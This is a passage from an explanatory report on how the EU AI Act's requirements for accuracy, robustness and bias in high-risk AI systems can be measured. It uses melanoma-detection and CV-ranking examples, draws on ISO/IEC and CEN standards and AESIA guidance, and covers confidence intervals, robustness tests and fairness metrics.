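For the detector's specificity, n is 9,980 and the interval is 95% plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. For recall, n is only 20, because recall is calculated only from people who have melanoma. The approximation then gives a range of 77% to 103%, although recall cannot exceed 100%. Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small samples, gives about 70% to 97%. A test on 10,000 people therefore cannot show whether the detector misses one melanoma in 30 or nearly one in three. With 200 melanomas and the same recall, the interval would narrow to 85–93%, but at this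 rate of disease the provider would need to test 100,000 people.

For more complicated metrics, developers commonly use bootstrapping. They draw cases at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the same size. They compute the metric on this set, repeat the process many times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The method only reuses cases already in the test set, so if that set has no patients with dark skin, the interval will not account for how the system performs on them.

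Manufacturers often approach the problem from the other end and ask how large a test must be. Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe a standard formula for this, the success-run theorem:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

Reliability here is the share of defects that the program catches in routine use. A program with 99% reliability would catch n defects in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. To show 99% reliability with 95% confidence, the usual values for high risk, n must be large enough that this probability is 5% or less. The test therefore needs 299 defects, and the program must catch all of them. A test that allows a few misses needs many more. A factory that makes few faulty heart valves may take a long time to collect 299 of them. At the disease rate in the example, collecting 299 melanomas would require a sample of about 150,000 people.

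### What the standards offer

The most established document is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification on assessing programs that sort cases into categories. AESIA draws on it for several rules of fair comparison. Developers should prepare the data in the same way for every model and test all models on the same cases, none of which may appear in the training data. They should also compare each model with a trivial one that always gives the most common answer, which would show that the 99.8% melanoma program does no better.

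A successor, ISO/IEC 4213, was still under development in July 2026. It will also cover regression (predicting a quantity), clustering and recommendation, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Recommendation is probably the closest of these to ranking CVs.

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, which names and defines the qualities an AI system should have. One of them, functional correctness, is close to what the Act means by accuracy. Europe has adopted an earlier edition, and a new one was in development in July 2026. SC 42 has also considered a standard on how to check functional correctness in a conformity assessment, ISO/IEC 26582. The proposal was open for voting until late April 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)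 helps produce.

Two draft standards will set out evaluation methods for particular kinds of task. The European prEN 18281 covers computer vision, which would include the melanoma detector, and ISO/IEC 23282 covers language processing, which is relevant to the CV-ranking program. ETUC reports that ISO/IEC 23282 defines evaluation methods, explains how to select and interpret them, and sets requirements for carrying them out. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that such task-specific standards will settle which errors matter most in a given use.

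The standard providers most need, prEN 18229-4 on accuracy, is public only as an abstract. It will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN, the German standards institute, does not offer a draft on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*.

The drafters could build on an older joint draft on accuracy and robustness. It had reached its final working-group version by February 2026, and JTC 21 was about to send it to the Commission. How much of that text survives in part 4 is not public. Experts may have been scarce from early on. An undated notice, StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, reports that the drafters were "urgently looking for experts". It cites the 2023 request, so it probably dates from before mid-2025.

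In its standardisation request, the European Commission ties the accuracy standards to Article 15(3), the duty to declare metrics, and asks that providers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels. This suggests that the result will be a process standard, in line with the Joint Research Centre's advice.

### Systems with open-ended output

All the metrics above assume that each case has one correct answer. If the CV-ranking program also writes a paragraph about each applicant, two good paragraphs about the same person may share hardly any words, and a fluent one may include a job the applicant never had. Before anyone can count true or false positives, someone has to decide what is an error and whether an invented job is worse than an omitted one.

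A provider can compare the text with a reference answer, or have people or another AI model grade it. Each method adds its own errors. It is also tempting to use whatever metric is easy to compute. In the complaints example, AESIA lists perplexity as an additional accuracy metric. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, which is only distantly related to how well it judges whether a complaint is true.

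Even short factual answers are difficult to grade. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a test built from questions that are easy for people. After checking that people could answer them, the researchers had 251 groups of related questions left. A quality audit then removed 115 of those groups, for reasons such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and problems with the automatic grader.

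An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers to the remaining questions. Another model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. The review did not cover answers marked right, so it could not show how many wrong answers the grader had accepted. The questions also had short, objective answers, which leave much less room for disagreement than a paragraph about a job applicant.

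### Consistent performance

Language models pose a further difficulty because they usually choose their words partly at random. A model can answer a question correctly and get the same question wrong a minute later, whereas a conventional melanoma detector normally gives the same result each time it processes the same image.

Kelly and colleagues measured how much this matters with an exam of 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variants that, for example, change the names or rearrange the picture. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

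They then calculated two main scores. The single-try score is the share of all answers that are correct. The strict score is the probability that a model gets 16 answers right, four for each of the four questions in a group. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is C(c,4) / C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. The researchers multiplied these probabilities for the four questions to get the strict score. One wrong answer among a group's 24 lowers the single-try score to 96% and the strict score to 33%.

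The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. Their strict scores averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The drop was steeper for lower-ranked models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which fell from 91% to 63%.

Part of the shortfall is arithmetic, because a system that is right 99% of the time, independently on each try, gets 16 in a row right only 85% of the time. Roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions where its answers varied.

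The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the 86% also doesn't estimate reliability in ordinary use. Human testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, and nobody tested whether they could do so 16 times.

Still, the exam shows how much a single average can hide, which matters for Article 15(1)'s requirement that high-risk systems "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. AESIA takes the obvious reading, that accuracy must not degrade after launch, and recommends that providers log and monitor the metrics. But a CV-ranking program built on a language model might keep the same average accuracy for years and still shortlist an applicant on Monday and reject the same CV on Tuesday, which is hard to call consistent performance. A provider could easily detect this by running each test case several times and reporting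 how often the result changes. Variation caused by a reworded or damaged CV is a matter of robustness.

### The duty to declare metrics

The accuracy figures and metrics that Articles 13 and 15(3) require in the instructions for use reach the buyer. The technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities, must go further. Annex IV requires it to include:

- the testing procedures, the test data and the metrics, with signed and dated test reports (point 2(g))
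- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for specific groups of people (point 3)
- an explanation of why the metrics suit this particular system (point 4)
- the plan for monitoring performance after sale (point 9)

Providers thus have to explain their choice of metric only in the documentation for the authorities. A hospital that buys a melanoma detector may learn that it is 95% accurate without learning why the provider chose that metric. Under Recital 74, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, providers should avoid "misunderstandings or misleading statements" when they declare performance. Claiming 99.8% accuracy for the program that always answers "no" would go against this recital even though the claim is true.

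Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe a form for the explanation. AESIA suggests a "model card", a summary sheet that gives the metrics, the cut-off and the reasons for it, the uncertainty, and how the provider arrived at each value, for instance by averaging five runs. It concedes that until someone standardises these cards, their reliability depends on the people who write them.

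An informative declaration for the melanoma detector would fit in a few lines. It could state that the provider tested the program on 10,000 people, 20 of whom had melanoma. It could add that the program found 90% of the melanomas (95% confidence interval 70–97%) and wrongly flagged 5% of the people without melanoma, so that about one in 29 of the people it flagged had the disease. Article 15(3) does not clearly require this much detail.

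### The benchmarks promised in Article 15(2)

Declarations would be easier to compare if all providers of melanoma detectors ran the same test. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, which could provide such a test. But the duty is weak, since it applies only "as appropriate", has no deadline and does not oblige anyone to build a benchmark. In 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still found it uncertain whether such benchmarks were being developed, or what form they would take.

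Recital 74 draws a parallel with the EU's rules on measuring instruments. An inspector can check a shop's scales with a reference weight because a kilogram is the same everywhere. The equivalent for a melanoma detector would be a trusted collection of diagnosed cases from patients like those doctors will use it on. Patients in a Finnish screening programme differ from those in a Spanish cancer clinic, so one collection might not suit both. Someone would also have to keep the cases from developers, as a later section explains.

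In the meantime, AESIA tells providers to use the benchmarks most common in the research community. Its examples for images include a collection of faces, as well as ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which consist largely of pictures of animals and everyday objects. A high score on any of these would be very weak evidence that a program can detect melanoma.

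## Measuring robustness

A melanoma detector that finds 90% of cancers in a clinic's own photographs may find far fewer after the clinic buys a new camera. Robustness describes how well a system's performance holds up when conditions differ from those of the accuracy test. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), defines it as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances".

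No system can maintain its performance under all conditions. For example, nobody can find a melanoma in a photograph taken in the dark. Testing for robustness therefore requires a narrower definition. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) narrow it by asking which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand.

### Robustness of what, and to what

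A robustness test usually tracks one of the metrics used for accuracy, such as precision for a filter that selects harmless videos for children, or recall for cameras that spot shoplifters. Poor lighting could greatly reduce one of these metrics and barely change the other, so a test that tracks the wrong one will miss the problem.

The list of disturbances a system should be robust to depends on where people will use it. Deliberate manipulation is a serious threat to a self-driving car but hardly matters when an epidemiologist forecasts the spread of a virus.

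Tamponi and colleagues compare studies of two medical programs that look similar. Both use a convolutional neural network, a common design for recognising images, to detect a disease.

| | Kidney cancer program | Tuberculosis program |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Microscope slides of tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Change tested | Six methods of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths | A move from a Chinese hospital's X-rays to an American collection |
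| Result reported | AUC before and after, and the share of attacks that succeeded | AUC before and after |

Suppose both programs lost five points of AUC. This would mean that tampering with the slides does limited damage to the kidney program's performance, and that the tuberculosis program works almost as well on another country's patients. The kidney program might still fail on slides stained by a different laboratory, and the tuberculosis program might be easy to fool with a doctored X-ray. A single "robustness score" of minus five would make the programs look equally robust, even though the two tests measure different things in the same unit.

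The tuberculosis study also illustrates how hard it is to change one thing at a time. The Chinese images show confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones show features associated with it, mixed with other lung abnormalities. If AUC falls, the cause could be the new population or the new definition of a positive case.

ISO/IEC's draft separates changes within the system's intended domain from changes that lead outside it. For a program that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, a cheap microphone or a rare loan word is within the domain, and Austrian German is outside it. A different mix of familiar cases also counts as a change. If the program gets 95% of men's words right and 85% of women's, it averages 90% with equal numbers of men and women. With 80% men the average rises to 93%, and with 80% women it falls to 87%, although the program's accuracy for each group is unchanged.

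### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The main international documents on testing robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1 is a 2021 technical report that JTC 21 adopted as a European document in December 2023 (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023)). The report gives background on existing methods and sorts them into three groups. Statistical methods measure results on test data, formal methods use mathematical proof, and empirical methods rely on field trials, benchmarks and expert judgement.

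Part 1 sets no requirements, so it cannot support a presumption of conformity. The Commission has not cited it, so it is not a harmonised standard, although Tamponi and colleagues call it one. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) correctly lists it as non-harmonised and optional.

Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is still a draft. Greece's standards body has put the version dated 8 December 2025 online. The draft includes two kinds of test, one measuring how much performance drops and the other estimating how often the system fails.

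No part of the standard is dedicated to empirical methods. For the melanoma detector, a field trial might mean running it for three months in five clinics, each with its own cameras and staff. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a nurse photographing moles through a plastic dressing. But a field trial is slow, hard to repeat, and reveals only the problems that occur in those clinics during the trial.

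### Measuring the loss of performance

The most direct test measures the same metric twice:

drop = metric on normal data − metric on disturbed data

The tester needs a data set, a metric and a way to disturb the data, such as blurring photographs or adding power-line noise to heart recordings. The test produces one number for each disturbance. If a detector finds 180 of 200 melanomas in sharp photographs and 164 in blurred ones, its recall drops by eight percentage points, from 90% to 82%. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the system counts as robust to blur if the drop is below a threshold set before the test.

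The draft requires testers to examine each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Ten disturbances at three strengths make 30 tests, and testing every pair at every combination of strengths adds 405. Someone has to decide which combinations are meaningful, and a provider facing a deadline will be tempted to choose only a few.

A small drop can also make a bad system look good. If one detector's score falls from 95% to 85% and another's from 70% to 68%, the second has the smaller drop but is worse in both conditions. Anyone who reports a drop should therefore also report the starting score.

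Gains and losses can also cancel out. If blurring makes a detector miss ten melanomas it had found and find ten it had missed, the drop is zero, yet twenty patients get a different answer. To catch this, a tester can compare the answers case by case:

failure rate = disturbed cases with an unacceptable change in output / all disturbed cases

For text, the draft suggests swapping neighbouring letters or adding a random web address, then checking whether the output changes. This test is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But a program that outputs "no melanoma" for everyone never changes its answer, so it gets a perfect failure rate of zero.

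Both measures cover only the disturbances that someone chose, and developers who know the list can train their models for it, as a later section describes. Random disturbances are also less damaging than deliberate ones. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, which the draft mentions, calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. A photograph altered this way can look unchanged to a doctor and still cause errors in a detector that handles random noise well.

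### Proving that the output cannot change

If an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Formal methods can rule this out within a fixed limit. The property to prove, in a simple form, is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a test input, such as a photograph, x′ is an altered version of it, and f(x) is the system's answer for x. The distance between the two versions is ‖x′ − x‖, for example the largest change to any pixel, and ε is the largest distance allowed.

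Nobody could check every altered version of an image. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10^1465 versions.

A proof covers all input changes up to a given size at once. For example, a very simple program might compute the score 2a − b from two measurements, a and b, and raise an alarm when the score is above 0.5. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.9. If each measurement may change by up to ε, the lowest possible score is 2(0.6 − ε) − (0.3 + ε), or 0.9 − 3ε. The alarm therefore stays on as long as each measurement changes by less than about 0.133.

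A neural network chains together thousands or millions of such sums, with a nonlinear function applied after most of them. Abstract interpretation, one approach to checking such a network, carries a range of possible values through it layer by layer. The ranges are kept wide to be safe, so the final one may cross the cut-off even if no real photograph would. A formal method can therefore produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, according to the draft of part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022).

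AESIA (2025) notes in its guide to robustness that methods using simple ranges can handle large networks but give imprecise results, while more precise methods do not scale. It also warns that a proof assuming exact arithmetic may not hold on a computer that rounds at every step.

The main limitation of such a proof is that it usually covers only the neighbourhood of one test photograph and gives no guarantee for the next patient's. If the detector was wrong about the original, the proof shows only that it makes the same mistake on nearby images. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of many real changes. Moving the camera slightly alters almost every pixel, while a few dark pixels in the right place might turn a harmless mole into a suspicious one.

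"Global" proofs, which cover all possible inputs, are more practical when each input has a clear meaning. ISO/IEC's example is an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs can be limited to the values expected in real use. It is much harder to say which combinations of pixels make up a valid photograph of skin.

### Estimating the failure rate by sampling

Sampling gives up certainty in exchange for tests that work on almost any system. The tester draws disturbances at random from a chosen distribution D and estimates the probability of a failure:

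p = P(f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)), where δ is drawn from D

Under the draft of part 3, a system counts as robust if this probability is below a critical value chosen in advance. The draft doesn't specify the critical value or the number of samples.

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 disturbances and sees no failures. The success-run theorem, turned round, gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result:

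p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

If a system has no failures in 3,000 test samples, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%. When there are no failures, this upper bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of samples. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The claim holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. If the 3,000 disturbances changed the brightness of photographs by up to 10%, the result gives no bound for a clinic whose lamp makes them 30% darker. It also gives no bound for deliberate attacks. A harmful alteration that turns up once in a billion random draws will almost certainly be missing from the sample, but an attacker can search for it.

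The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. A tester could reach 3,000 samples by making 100 disturbed versions of each of 30 photographs. In the worst case, all 100 versions of a photograph pass or fail together, and the test gives only as much information as 30 independent samples. The upper bound for the failure rate on new photographs is then about 9.5%. If a report gives only the total, readers can't tell this test from one that used 3,000 separate photographs.

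To show a failure rate below one in a million by this method, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure. The draft points to techniques from reliability engineering that need fewer tests, such as multi-level splitting, which divides the path to a rare failure into stages. If a disturbance has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of six stages, the overall chance is one in a million, and the tester can estimate the chance at each stage with a modest sample.

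The draft describes these methods as "not sound", which means they cannot guarantee that there are no failures. However, they can search much more widely than proof-based methods, and any failure they find is real.

The draft also suggests some indirect measures that should be used with more caution. For example, it treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of robustness. Entropy is low when a model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer, even if that answer is wrong, so the program that always answers "no melanoma" could have an entropy of zero.

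### Other AI systems and language models

All three parts of ISO/IEC 24029 address neural networks, and Tamponi and colleagues find that the standards leave other kinds of AI largely uncovered. Some of the methods work on any system, since a drop in recall can be measured without knowing how the program works. But the Fast Gradient Sign Method needs a model whose error changes smoothly with the input, and a decision tree's output changes in jumps. For example, a tree might reject every applicant with less than two years' experience, so a difference of one day could decide the case.

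Tables of personal data also cause difficulties, because there is no obvious way to measure how much a nurse from Porto differs from an accountant from Lille. For photographs, it is easy to specify a difference of at most 1% in brightness. In AESIA's promotion example, the provider finds no suitable formal method and combines statistical and empirical ones.

Large language models are neural networks, but almost all the assumptions behind the tests fit them poorly. According to the draft of part 2, the number of valid English sentences is infinite. The distance between two sentences is also a poor guide to how much their meanings differ. Adding the word "not" to a CV is a tiny change that should alter the result, while rephrasing the whole CV should not.

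Much the same problem affects the output. If the CV-ranking program writes a paragraph about each applicant, f(x′) = f(x) would require exactly the same paragraph for x′ as for x. A tester who accepts paragraphs with the same meaning faces the same grading problems as when measuring accuracy.

Language models may also give different answers to the same input. If the program reverses its decision in 4% of repeated runs on the same CV and in 7% of runs after rewording, the rewording adds only about three percentage points. Without the repeated runs, a tester would attribute all seven points to the rewording.

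Many formal methods require access to a model's internal values, which a company that builds its product on another firm's model often cannot see. AESIA mentions a way to verify the type of network behind language models by calculating limits layer by layer, but this falls well short of proving that a hiring program will treat two versions of a CV alike.

More specific tests exist. Tamponi and colleagues mention MedFuzz, which adds misleading details about the patient to medical questions and tests how models answer them. This seems more promising than pixel distances, because experts in the field can judge whether an added detail should affect the answer. But someone has to design a separate test for each kind of use.

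### What is public about the European standard

The standard meant to cover all this, prEN 18229-5, is public only as a project entry. DIN lists it under JTC 21's working group on foundational and societal aspects, but gives no summary, text or Enquiry date.

For the earlier joint draft on accuracy and robustness, Serbia's standards institute, ISS, records a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026.

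The Joint Research Centre wants a small number of standards that cover all sectors but are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible. They propose a general standard with more detailed ones beneath it, each listing the disturbances that matter in a field such as healthcare, and a repository of test methods to support them.

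The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 suggests that their concern is justified. It requires the provider to define the system's domain, choose the disturbances, set the thresholds and document the reasons. A maker of melanoma detectors could follow these steps but test only for slight changes in brightness and not for new cameras. An assessor who knows dermatology would object, but one who doesn't might accept the file because it is complete. However, JTC 21 has yet to finish even the general standard, and a separate list for every field would take many more years.

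### The Spanish guide as interim advice

In the meantime, providers can use AESIA's non-binding robustness guide of 10 December 2025. Its method has six steps: set the goals and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider repeats the process from an earlier step until the system meets the goals.

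Repeating a test makes it easier to pass. Suppose a system that is not robust enough has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the provider makes ineffective changes and tests it ten times on fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass is 89%. If the provider reuses the same data, its developers gradually learn what is in the test. The guide would be safer if it told providers to keep one set of data for a single final test.

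The guide reuses the two examples from AESIA's guide to accuracy. For the program that checks complaints to the police, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly changes 5% of the words using a general Spanish vocabulary list, and studies how the program's answers change. This test is easy to carry out and addresses the real risk that a single keyword changes the decision.

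The procedure is also rather crude. It changes ten words in a 200-word complaint. If one of them is "knife", the new text may describe a different event, and a changed answer could be correct. Real complaints vary in other ways, such as dialect, dictation errors or events that a frightened person tells out of order. The example also gives no limit on how many answers may change.

Elsewhere the guide uses its terms loosely. It describes a "formal" method for the same program, in which the provider builds a second function from word frequencies and compares its answers with the program's. Agreement between the two does not prove anything about complaints that neither has processed. Most of the robustness metrics in the guide's annex, such as Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, are ordinary measures of accuracy or agreement, and they indicate robustness only if the provider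 compares their values before and after a disturbance.

The guide is stronger on practical matters. It tells providers to test on hardware like that of the final system, because slower machines or different rounding can change the results. In the promotion example, the provider sets minimum processing speeds so that no employee loses a place in the ranking because their score was calculated late.

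### Faults and feedback loops

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This requirement is broader than robustness to disturbed inputs. Possible solutions under the article include backup and fail-safe plans.

The formulas above do not measure whether a system has backups, such as a spare server. In AESIA's examples, the police program runs in several data centres so that one breakdown does not stop people from filing complaints. The promotion program draws on several databases, any of which may fail to deliver an employee's records. It therefore alerts staff when it has less information than average about an employee, and produces a second ranking with estimates for the missing data.

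Backups help only against faults they do not share. If two independent servers are each down 1% of the time, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. But two copies of the same melanoma detector will miss the same melanomas. A fail-safe plan might instead hand unusual photographs to a doctor, which ISO/IEC's draft allows as a way to achieve robustness. The tester then has to measure how reliably the system recognises unusual photographs.

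Article 15(4) also requires providers to deal with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. Suppose the CV-ranking program learns every month from managers' ratings of new employees, and it wrongly marks down people who studied at evening schools. Few of them are hired, so the program receives few ratings that could correct the mistake. The people it favours may still perform well, so its measured precision looks high.

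One remedy is for the employer to interview a small random sample of the applicants the program rejected. This takes time, but without it nobody learns how good those applicants were. ISO/IEC's draft requires testers to use both old and new data when they assess a system that keeps learning. This can show whether the system has become worse at something it used to do well, but it won't reveal a feedback loop if both sets contain only people the program selected.

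AESIA advises providers to apply the same precautions to systems that they retrain periodically. In its police example, officers can correct the program when it misjudges a complaint, and the provider uses these corrections in later versions. The corrections may be skewed. If officers investigate a complaint less thoroughly because the program called it false, they will rarely discover that it was true.

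Drift, unlike a feedback loop, happens without any influence from the system. AESIA describes two forms of drift. The inputs may change, as when a new type of fraud appears in complaints, or the right answer to the same input may change, as when a job starts to require a licence that many previously suitable applicants lack. Retraining on recent data can help with drift, but it may reinforce the error in a feedback loop.

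### The border with cybersecurity

Cybersecurity, covered by Article 15(5), differs from robustness mainly in that it concerns deliberate attempts by unauthorised people to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. For example, a job applicant might hide white text in a CV.

The draft standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is further along than the one on robustness. It entered Enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). The sample published by iTeh Standards shows that it covers manipulated training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause significantly different and unwanted behaviour. ISO/IEC's draft includes resistance to adversarial examples in robustness, so the manipulated kidney slides could serve as evidence for both robustness and cybersecurity.

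## Measuring bias

A CV-ranking program can be accurate on average and handle badly scanned CVs well, yet still reject suitable candidates from one group more often than from another. Article 10 addresses this problem by requiring providers to check their data sets for harmful biases and correct them where necessary.

Read literally, Article 10 imposes a duty to inspect data, which the provider of a hiring system could fulfil without ever counting who gets an interview. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), who work for the French financial supervisor, reject this reading in *L'équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier*. They argue that Article 10 concerns the possible effects of using a system, so its requirements can really apply only to the system's outputs or to the decisions that follow from them. They have a point, because a data set with equal numbers of men and women can still produce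 a program that prefers men, and counting rows would not reveal this. But their discussion paper is not an official position, and the wording of Article 10 would support a provider that checked only its data.

### Bias, unwanted bias and discrimination

The Act covers only biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and it does not define "bias" itself.

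The international standards define bias much more broadly, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", according to *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023), a talk by a delegate to the standards committees. A program that ranks licensed nurses above unlicensed ones for a nursing job is biased in this sense, even though it should rank them that way. The standards therefore deal with "unwanted" bias, which raises the question of who decides which bias is unwanted.

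Discrimination is a legal conclusion. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is openly based on a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, from indirect discrimination. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), automated decisions mostly raise questions of indirect discrimination. It occurs, whether or not anyone intends it, when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

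Unwanted bias, unequal outcomes between groups and illegal discrimination do not always coincide, as some invented cases show. If the program is worse at reading CVs made in one word processor, that is unwanted bias, but it probably breaks no equality law. If a delivery firm requires a driving licence and so rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, the difference may be lawful because drivers need licences. If an employer asks for a program that favours recent graduates because it wants young staff, the bias is quite possibly illegal even though the employer wants it.

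### Five measures and one hiring example

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs. In group A 50 are qualified, and in group B 20 are. A program shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
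| Total shortlisted | 50 | 32 |
| Selection rate (shortlisted / applicants) | 50% | 32% |
| True-positive rate (recall) | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

The impact ratio compares selection rates:

impact ratio = lowest group selection rate / highest group selection rate

Here it is 32% / 50%, or 0.64. The US four-fifths rule and New York City's audit law both use this ratio. The other common measures each require some probability to be equal across groups:

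- **Demographic parity:** P(shortlisted | A) = P(shortlisted | B)
- **Equal opportunity:** P(shortlisted | qualified, A) = P(shortlisted | qualified, B)
- **Equalised odds:** equal opportunity, and also P(shortlisted | unqualified, A) = P(shortlisted | unqualified, B)
- **Predictive parity:** P(qualified | shortlisted, A) = P(qualified | shortlisted, B)

The program satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly. It fails demographic parity, because a member of group B is much less likely to reach the shortlist. It also fails predictive parity, because half of the shortlisted people from group B are unqualified, compared with a fifth of those from group A. A recruiter who notices this may distrust every shortlisted applicant from group B, including the 16 who are qualified.

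Chhun and colleagues sort bias measures into three families, each based on a different idea of fairness. Independence requires equal outcomes across groups, separation requires equal error rates, and sufficiency requires decisions to be equally reliable for each group.

The impact ratio can improve as a program becomes less accurate. In this example, a perfect program would shortlist all 50 qualified applicants from group A and all 20 from group B, which gives a ratio of 0.40. A program that chose at random would score about 1, because random errors bring the two selection rates closer together. A low ratio still matters, since it may well reflect an unfair idea of who is qualified. But a provider that is told only to raise the ratio can do so by making its program less accurate.

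### Why a program cannot pass every test

The conflict between these measures is mathematical. It came to public attention in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a US program for predicting reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Two mathematical results explain how both claims could be true.

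Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, used a relation that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates, PPV is precision, and p is the share of the group that is qualified. If two groups have the same precision and the same true-positive rate but different values of p, their false-positive rates must differ.

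In the hiring example, p is 0.5 for group A and 0.2 for group B. Suppose the provider wants 80% precision in both groups and keeps the true-positive rate at 80%. Group A's false-positive rate stays at 20%, but group B's has to fall to 5%. The program would then shortlist 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people from group B. An unqualified applicant from group A would be four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from group B, and the impact ratio would drop to 0.40.

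When the groups have different shares of qualified applicants, a program can have both equal error rates and equal precision only if it makes no false positives. A program that shortlisted 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else would have equal error rates and 100% precision in both. Hardly any real hiring program is that good, and its impact ratio would still be 0.40.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for programs that give each person a probability of being qualified. The first of its three conditions is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too. All three conditions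 can hold only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the program predicts perfectly. They can all nearly hold only if one of those situations nearly holds.

Demographic parity would require the program to shortlist 50 people from group B as well. Only 20 people in that group are qualified, so at least 30 of those shortlisted would be unqualified, and the program's precision for group B could not exceed 40%.

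Nearly every hiring program whose applicant groups differ would fail a standard that required both equalised odds and predictive parity. The standard's drafters therefore have to choose one measure, set different measures for different uses, or leave the choice to the provider. Chhun and colleagues conclude that whoever chooses should state the trade-off openly.

Correcting a bias also requires choosing a method. Chhun and colleagues describe methods that change the training data, the training objective or the trained model's decisions. Changing the decisions is often simplest, for example by setting a lower cut-off for group B. But this cut-off treats two applicants with the same score differently because of their group, which may itself be direct discrimination. EU law allows positive action only within limits, so a correction that satisfies the metric may create a legal problem.

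### When the labels or the samples are poor

All these measures except the impact ratio and demographic parity require data on who is really qualified. In practice, that data comes from the judgements of past recruiters, which may have been wrong.

Suppose 35 people in group B were qualified, but recruiters labelled only 20 of them as qualified. The program shortlists 16 of those 20. It treats the other 15 as unqualified and shortlists 20% of them, which is three people. Its actual true-positive rate for group B is therefore 19 out of 35, or 54%, while the measured rate is 80%. Equalised odds appears to hold, and checking against the same labels would not reveal the error. Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, so it is worth computing even for someone who doubts that equal selection rates are the right goal.

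The small samples also make these estimates imprecise. With 100 applicants in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for an impact ratio of 0.64 runs from about 0.45 to 0.91. The true-positive rate for group B is based on only 20 people and could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Chhun and colleagues recommend reporting such intervals.

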